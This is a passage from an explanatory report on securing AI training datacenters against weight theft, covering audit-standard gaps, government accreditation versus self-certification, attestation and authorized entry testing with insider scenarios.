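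Even a well-executed audit can also miss what matters most at an AI site. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and NIST's SP 800-53, with the needs of AI training. Its main finding was that they "were not designed to secure the AI training context". For example, they have no common terms for events such as the theft of model weights. They also don't classify checkpoints and training runs as critical data, so an auditor may check the customer database carefully without checking who can read the checkpoints.

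The foundation recommends building on SP 800-53 with additions for AI. Without these additions, it warns, companies must either treat an AI site like an ordinary datacenter or invent their own controls, which outsiders can't easily assess. It studied only sites with a single owner and a single tenant. A site with three companies has the same gaps, as well as gaps between the companies' contracts.

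### Government accreditation and self-certification

Government accreditation is stricter because the organization that wants to open a site can't approve it itself. A US intelligence agency can't use a secure room until a government official has accredited the room. FedRAMP, the program for cloud services that federal agencies use, requires an independent assessor to test the controls before the government authorizes a service. The authorization covers only a defined set of systems, so a provider with FedRAMP High authorization for its government cloud may run an AI company's training cluster outside that set.

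The SL5 draft, by contrast, relies on self-certification by the company's own security officer, and asks whether such certification is meaningful. The officer has a strong reason to certify compliance. If 100,000 accelerators stand idle for a week while workers rebuild a wall, the company loses about $50 million in computing time at $3 an hour each. The officer may also report to the executive who promised customers an opening date.

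For years, the Pentagon let contractors certify their own compliance with its rules for protecting sensitive information. In 2019, its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the required controls. The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) largely in response. Contractors can still assess themselves for the least sensitive work, but many others need an outside assessor, and government staff assess those at the highest level.

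This experience suggests that self-certification is too weak for a site meant to resist the most capable states. Government accreditation also has problems. The government would need many more skilled inspectors, and companies would have to give them sensitive details. US officials may also have no authority over a datacenter in another country. Government control doesn't guarantee good practice either, as auditors showed when they visited NSA sites and found unlocked racks. An independent private assessor who makes surprise visits could be a reasonable compromise, especially if the AI company's customers or insurers choose the assessor.

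Guo and Tomlinson recommend designing datacenters to produce compliance results in real time. Attestation could show an AI company, without a visit, that every server is running approved firmware. It can't show whether two technicians were present when somebody opened a server, so the company would also need the door records and camera footage.

### Paying people to break in

An entry test shows whether the controls work when somebody tries to defeat them. The operator hires specialists to try to get into the data hall by following employees through doors, copying badges or posing as vendor technicians. Only a few managers know about the test, and the testers carry a letter saying who authorized it.

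The letter has to come from everyone with authority over the building. In September 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test security at several courthouses. Two of its employees got into one at night and set off the alarm. The county sheriff arrested them despite their letter because he believed the state had no right to authorize a break-in at a county-owned building. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2020, and the county later agreed to pay the two men $600,000. An AI company that sends testers into a leased building without the landlord's consent could expose them to arrest too.

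Most entry tests imitate outsiders. To test the controls against insiders, the operator should give the testers a real badge and a valid work order, then have them try to leave with a marked dummy drive, plug an unapproved device into a server or spend five minutes alone at an open rack. The landlord's guards, the provider's technicians and the vendor's staff should all be tested without warning, since a thief would look for the group with the weakest controls.

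A few successful tests are weak evidence that exit checks work. If guards stop all ten attempts to carry out a drive, the true chance of getting one past them could still be as high as 26 percent, because guards with that failure rate would stop ten in a row about one time in 20. If they stop 30 in a row, that upper limit falls to about 10 percent. A site that tests its exit once a year would need 30 years to run that many tests, so monthly tests are much more informative. The operator should also send the results to the AI company, which otherwise has to trust that the guards are effective.
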